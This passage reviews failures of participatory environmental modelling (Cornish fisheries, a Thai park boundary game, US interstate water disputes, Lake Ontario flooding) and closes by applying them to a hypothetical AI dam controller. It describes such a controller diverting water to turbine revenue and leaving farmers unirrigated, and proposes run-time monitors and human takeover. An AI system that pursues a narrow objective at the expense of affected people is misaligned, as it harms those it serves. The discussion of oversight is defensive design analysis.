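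Invest in Fish South West in England had a similar problem on a larger scale. European Sources Online's *Compromise sought over managing produce of seas* reports the launch of the three-year, €2.4 million project, which aimed to promote "bottom-up" management at a time when Cornish fishers felt a "cultural gulf" between themselves and regulators. Fishers, sea anglers, restaurateurs, retailers, scientists and environmental groups took part. A computer model simulated how measures such as paying boats to leave the fleet would affect fish stocks and the regional economy over ten years.

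The project produced a set of options, and its chairman hoped it would become a blueprint for the rest of the UK and Europe. But as World Fishing reported, the measures would have a major effect only if the whole EU adopted them. Some participants wanted still more. IEEP's *Analysis of the Legal and Institutional Policies Relating to the South West*, a legal review of the stakeholders' priorities, begins with withdrawal from the EU's Common Fisheries Policy. No regional model could deliver that. (The UK left the policy in 2020, as a result of a national referendum.)

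Röckmann and colleagues also mention that the team struggled to fit fishers' practical knowledge into a bio-economic model while building it. The model had an interface designed for non-experts, but stakeholders have generally not run such models themselves, often because they lack the time. Squires and Renn (2011), in *Can Participatory Modelling Support Social Learning in Marine Fisheries?*, see a tension between producing evidence for policy and creating knowledge together. Squires, the project's scientific manager, and Renn, who moderated its discussions, stress that participants need clear expectations from the start.

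These accounts contain no criticism of the model's forecasts, and the project got rival groups to agree on recommendations, including wider membership of regional fisheries committees. The main disappointment was that the model and the regional consensus did not change European rules.

### A game board and a park boundary

In 2006, the boundary of a new national park in northern Thailand was about to be drawn near two villages of Mien people, an ethnic minority. Thai law bans most human activity inside parks, and the poorest villagers depended on bamboo shoots, mushrooms and palm fruit from the forest. Barnaud, Le Page and colleagues, who ran the project, report in *Spatial representations are not neutral* (2013) that they used a role-playing game and an agent-based model throughout, and that the game's board helped to cause the trouble. Their account differs from that of Sterling and colleagues,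 who think games rescued the talks from a spatial model.

The researchers had made the board abstract so that it showed no real place, but it still had squares of forest and farmland, and players could mark a boundary on it with sticks. At the first joint workshop, the park's officers placed the boundary without consulting the villagers, and nobody discussed it openly. People then talked more freely while ranking cards with topics such as land and forest products. But soon they were pointing at the board again and arguing about the boundary, and the talks stalled. A village leader thought there was no point in discussing anything else until they had settled the boundary.

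The next day, the researchers asked everyone to imagine one shared area with no boundary. They ran the agent-based model under three sets of rules and showed the results as graphs instead of maps. These are the average savings of the poorest households after ten simulated years:

| Rules | Savings (baht) |
|---|---|
| No limit on gathering, no new fields in the forest | −413 |
| Gatherers always leave some behind, no new fields | 16,093 |
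| Gatherers always leave some behind, new fields allowed | −10,640 |

The villagers and the park could now see that they both gained from limits on gathering and clearing. They signed a memorandum covering these limits and fire protection. The better-off villagers had little to gain directly, but supported it because good relations with the park might help them when talks about the boundary resumed.

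The board may have influenced what people talked about, though it contained no false information about the forest. The park was about to fix its boundary, so people might have returned to that subject without the board. Barnaud and colleagues therefore offer their view of maps as a hypothesis. The agreement also left the location of the boundary open.

The researchers left the villagers' places of worship out of the model because these were tied to particular spots and would have brought back the boundary. That was sensible for a model meant to start a conversation, but an environment model with the same omission would give a verifier no way to protect those places.

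### Two disputes over water

Alabama, Florida and Georgia share two river systems, the Alabama–Coosa–Tallapoosa (ACT) and the Apalachicola–Chattahoochee–Flint (ACF). In 1990, Alabama sued the US Army Corps of Engineers over plans to give the Atlanta area more water from federal reservoirs. The states and the Corps put the case on hold in 1992 and began a joint study, which included shared vision models of the basins. In 1997, Congress approved two agreements that gave the states until the end of 1998 to agree on how to divide the water.

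The states repeatedly extended the deadline. The ACF agreement expired in 2003 and the ACT agreement in 2004, both without a formula, and they went back to court. Florida later sued Georgia in the Supreme Court, which ruled for Georgia in 2021 because Florida had not proved that Georgia's water use caused the collapse of Florida's oyster fishery.

The three states could use a shared model to predict how each division of the water would affect Atlanta's supply and Florida's oysters. But the model couldn't settle which state should accept less water, and all three had to agree. The lawsuit, which began before the modelling, was an early sign of this conflict. Better hydrology might have narrowed the argument about oysters, but Georgia would still have wanted the water for its growth and Florida for its fishery.

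The International Joint Commission, which oversees waters that Canada and the United States share, ran a study from 2000 to 2006 in which interest groups helped build a shared vision model. They used it to compare rules for releasing water from Lake Ontario through a dam on the St Lawrence River. After years of further argument, the commission chose Plan 2014, which lets the lake's level vary more naturally to restore wetlands. Shoreline property owners had opposed the plan.

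The plan took effect in January 2017. That spring, the lake rose to its highest level since records began in 1918, and in 2019 it rose slightly higher. Many residents blamed the plan, and New York State sued the commission. The commission's experts attributed the floods mainly to extreme rain and inflows. They calculated that the lake would have risen to nearly the same level under the old rules, because releasing much more water would have flooded people downstream around Montreal.

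Residents complained that Plan 2014 caused the floods and that it put more risk on the shoreline. The first claim looks weak, although the analysis against it came from the bodies responsible for the plan. The second is stronger, because the studies behind the plan had predicted somewhat higher costs along the shoreline. The model included those costs, and the planners had accepted them in return for benefits elsewhere.

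A flood can be the worst in a century and still be within the range of a simulation, so a record flood does not prove that a model was too narrow. The planners had tested their rules on long artificial sequences of wet and dry years as well as on the historical record.

### Causes, early signs and when to stop

These cases suggest six causes of failure. The signs and stopping points below are proposals for a team like the one at the invented dam, and nobody has tested them as a set.

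| Cause | Where it appeared | Early sign | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong question | North Sea lobster | Participants and modellers give different answers when asked what the model is for | Two meetings pass without an agreed question |
| A group is absent or overpowered | Thai park, Subtropical Thicket | One side makes a decision in the workshop and nobody objects | The stronger side won't reconsider the decision after hearing the others separately |
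| Too much complexity | Subtropical Thicket, Namaqualand | Participants can't explain a part of the model that they supplied | A simpler model or a spreadsheet ranks the options in the same order |
| Conflict over shares | ACT and ACF | A lawsuit or rival legal claim exists before the modelling starts | Everyone accepts the results and still rejects every division |
| No link to a decision | Sangha, Invest in Fish | Nobody can name the person who will act on the results | No one with authority will commit to a written reply by a set date |
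| Events outside the modelled range | Mediterranean swordfish | Participants ask about conditions the model can't represent | An observation falls outside everything the model allows |

In the swordfish case, another part of JAKFISH, Greek fishers asked how climate change would affect the routes the fish take. The scientists left the question out because they knew too little even to guess. The project still produced a useful recommendation, a seasonal closure of the fishery. But someone calculating a safety bound couldn't leave out a question like this just because they didn't know the answer.

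Stopping often means going back a step. The lobster team could have put its software aside and held the port meetings in the first year. In the ACF basin, a team could have kept the model as a common reference for the court and dropped the expectation that it would lead to a settlement. A team that finds an event outside the model's range should stop using the safety bound at once, but has more reason to continue modelling.

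Disagreement alone is a poor warning sign. Pastoors and colleagues report that, among six fisheries management systems in Europe, Australia and the United States, those in which more groups took part in decisions tended to have more disagreement about both facts and values. A workshop with little disagreement may have been attended by the wrong people, or may resemble the Thai game, where the villagers let the officers place the boundary.

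Conflicts over shares can stay hidden until the end of a project, as the one over Western Baltic herring did. A team at the dam could look for such a conflict in the first month by asking each group what it would do if the reservoir held a third less water.

### Why so few failures appear in print

Sterling and colleagues write that people in their field are often discouraged from publishing failures, and that the lessons from failures seldom fit into academic papers. Journal editors want findings, and funders may dislike reading that they paid for a model that was abandoned. Modellers also have to work with the same agencies and communities again.

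Suppose that 100 projects take place and half of them fail. If the teams publish 40 of the successes and 10 of the failures, a reader finds 50 reports and concludes that one project in five fails. Even a careful review of the literature can't correct for the 40 unpublished failures. *What's left before participatory modeling can fully support real-world environmental planning processes* (2021) examined a random sample of 60 case studies from published articles. It found that much work remained before the method could fully support planning, but its sample has the same limitation.

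The published failures are also unusual. The people who ran the lobster, Thai and landscape projects wrote the accounts of them, and each account has a lesson that reflects fairly well on its writers. Participants who left in disgust rarely write papers. Researchers tend to publish soon after the funding ends, so they miss what happens later. When Röckmann and colleagues wrote about the lobster case, they put a question mark next to its political role.

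In *The strength of failing (or how I learned to love ugly babies)* (2016), the groundwater modeller Randall Hunt asks colleagues to share modelling efforts that did not turn out as intended. Hunt and two co-authors had got their publisher to put the list of common errors from their textbook online for free, but by April 2026 the link no longer worked.

Companies that build AI systems would have strong reasons to keep quiet about failed projects, including lawsuits and competitors. Regulators could require them to register each participatory project publicly before the first workshop, along with the question it will address and the decision it is meant to inform. Outsiders could then at least count the projects that never reported a result.

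### When to choose another method

Participatory modelling takes months of people's time. Sterling and colleagues warn that when a project can't meet people's expectations, they may leave and be less willing to join the next one. For example, a resident who spends three evenings on a model that the operator ignores may not answer the next time somebody asks about the culvert.

In an emergency, someone has to decide quickly. If the dam is about to overflow, the operator should open the gates and warn the town, and the residents can help review the decision afterwards. But the team needs to have asked them beforehand who is likely to be on the gravel banks.

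Some questions are too simple to need a model built with the people affected. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether a pipe is half full of silt, and the resident with the log could say over the phone how often it blocked last year. The Namaqualand project suggests that comparing a few well-understood options doesn't need such a model either, because people mostly need reliable figures they can check.

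Other questions don't suit this method. If the farmers and the operator agree on how much water there is but disagree about who owns it, they need a negotiator or a judge. They could use an existing model in the negotiations, but building a new one together would mostly delay the argument over ownership. The method also isn't worth people's time if the developer has already decided everything that matters.

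Modellers should also avoid joint workshops when speaking openly could put people in danger. At the Thai workshop, a few villagers said they wanted to carry guns for hunting inside the park, in front of the officers who would enforce the ban. This seems to have done no harm, but a different park chief might have used their words against them. Private interviews can reduce the risk. If people could still be identified from the finished model, the team should leave the information out and assume the worst about that part of the environment.

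### Failures that carry over to an AI controller

The most common disappointment in these projects is a model that nobody acts on. That would rarely happen with an AI controller, which acts on its model every hour. The danger is that it would act on a model that is too rough for the purpose. Sandker and colleagues built their models to be thrown away, and one participant judged such a model "merely good to give very rough indications". A person reading the output can keep that in mind, but a controller would use a rough guess about rainfall the same way it uses a measured flow. Developers should therefore not use an existing workshop model to control the gates.

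Lack of a link to decisions can still do harm at one stage, when the model needs revision. Pastoors and colleagues describe a study of recreation in England's New Forest that found that models are of limited use in one-off projects and need to be based in the institutions that make decisions. At the dam, residents might try to report a new kind of blockage to a project team that disbanded a year ago, while the controller keeps running on the old model.

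Working from the wrong question does far more damage once a controller is running. JAKFISH lasted three years, and its lobster case reached its real question only near the end. In three years, a controller that decides once an hour would make 26,280 decisions. The remedy is to settle the question before the controller starts, but a developer with a delivery date may get tired of waiting and go ahead with only the operator's model.

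Excluding people also becomes more serious. A human gatekeeper who lives in the town might hear about the anglers in a shop or see them from the dam, and correct the omission informally. The controller has only its sensor data and its model, so the same omission can last for years.

Software can check hundreds of equations, far more than people in a workshop could work through, so a large model is less of an obstacle for the verifier than for the landowners of the Subtropical Thicket. But the guarantee also depends on people noticing what the model leaves out, which they cannot do unless they understand what it contains. A model that only the verifier can handle therefore loses the main advantage of building it with residents.

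A failure to agree on how to share the water may be the hardest to notice. Everyone knew when the three states couldn't agree on a formula, but a controller has to send each hour's water somewhere, so it divides the water whether or not anyone has agreed how. Suppose its objective counts the £300 it can earn by running an hour's water through the turbines but gives no value to crops. It will generate electricity all through July and leave the farmers with no water for irrigation in August, without breaking any flood limits. Until the groups agree, the developers could hold the controller to the shares under the old routine, although a group that already thinks those shares are unfair will object.

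Events outside the modelled range are the most dangerous problem, and the one that applies to an AI controller with the least change. The officials in charge of Lake Ontario's outflow used their authority to depart from Plan 2014 during the floods. The equivalent for a controller is a run-time monitor, backed by people who can take over the gates that night. This is more urgent for a controller that runs continuously, because it will be operating during every rare event.

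People will also blame controllers for floods that the controllers did not cause. If 50 towns each install one in the same year, and each town has an independent 1% chance of a street flood in the first twelve months, there is a 39% chance that at least one town floods in that time. Residents there will see a new system followed by a disaster, as residents on Lake Ontario did. The reviewers can replay the storm with the old routine operating the gates and compare the depth of water in the street. They should also run the replay on the residents' model, because a model that leaves out the culvert could wrongly suggest that the controller was not at fault.
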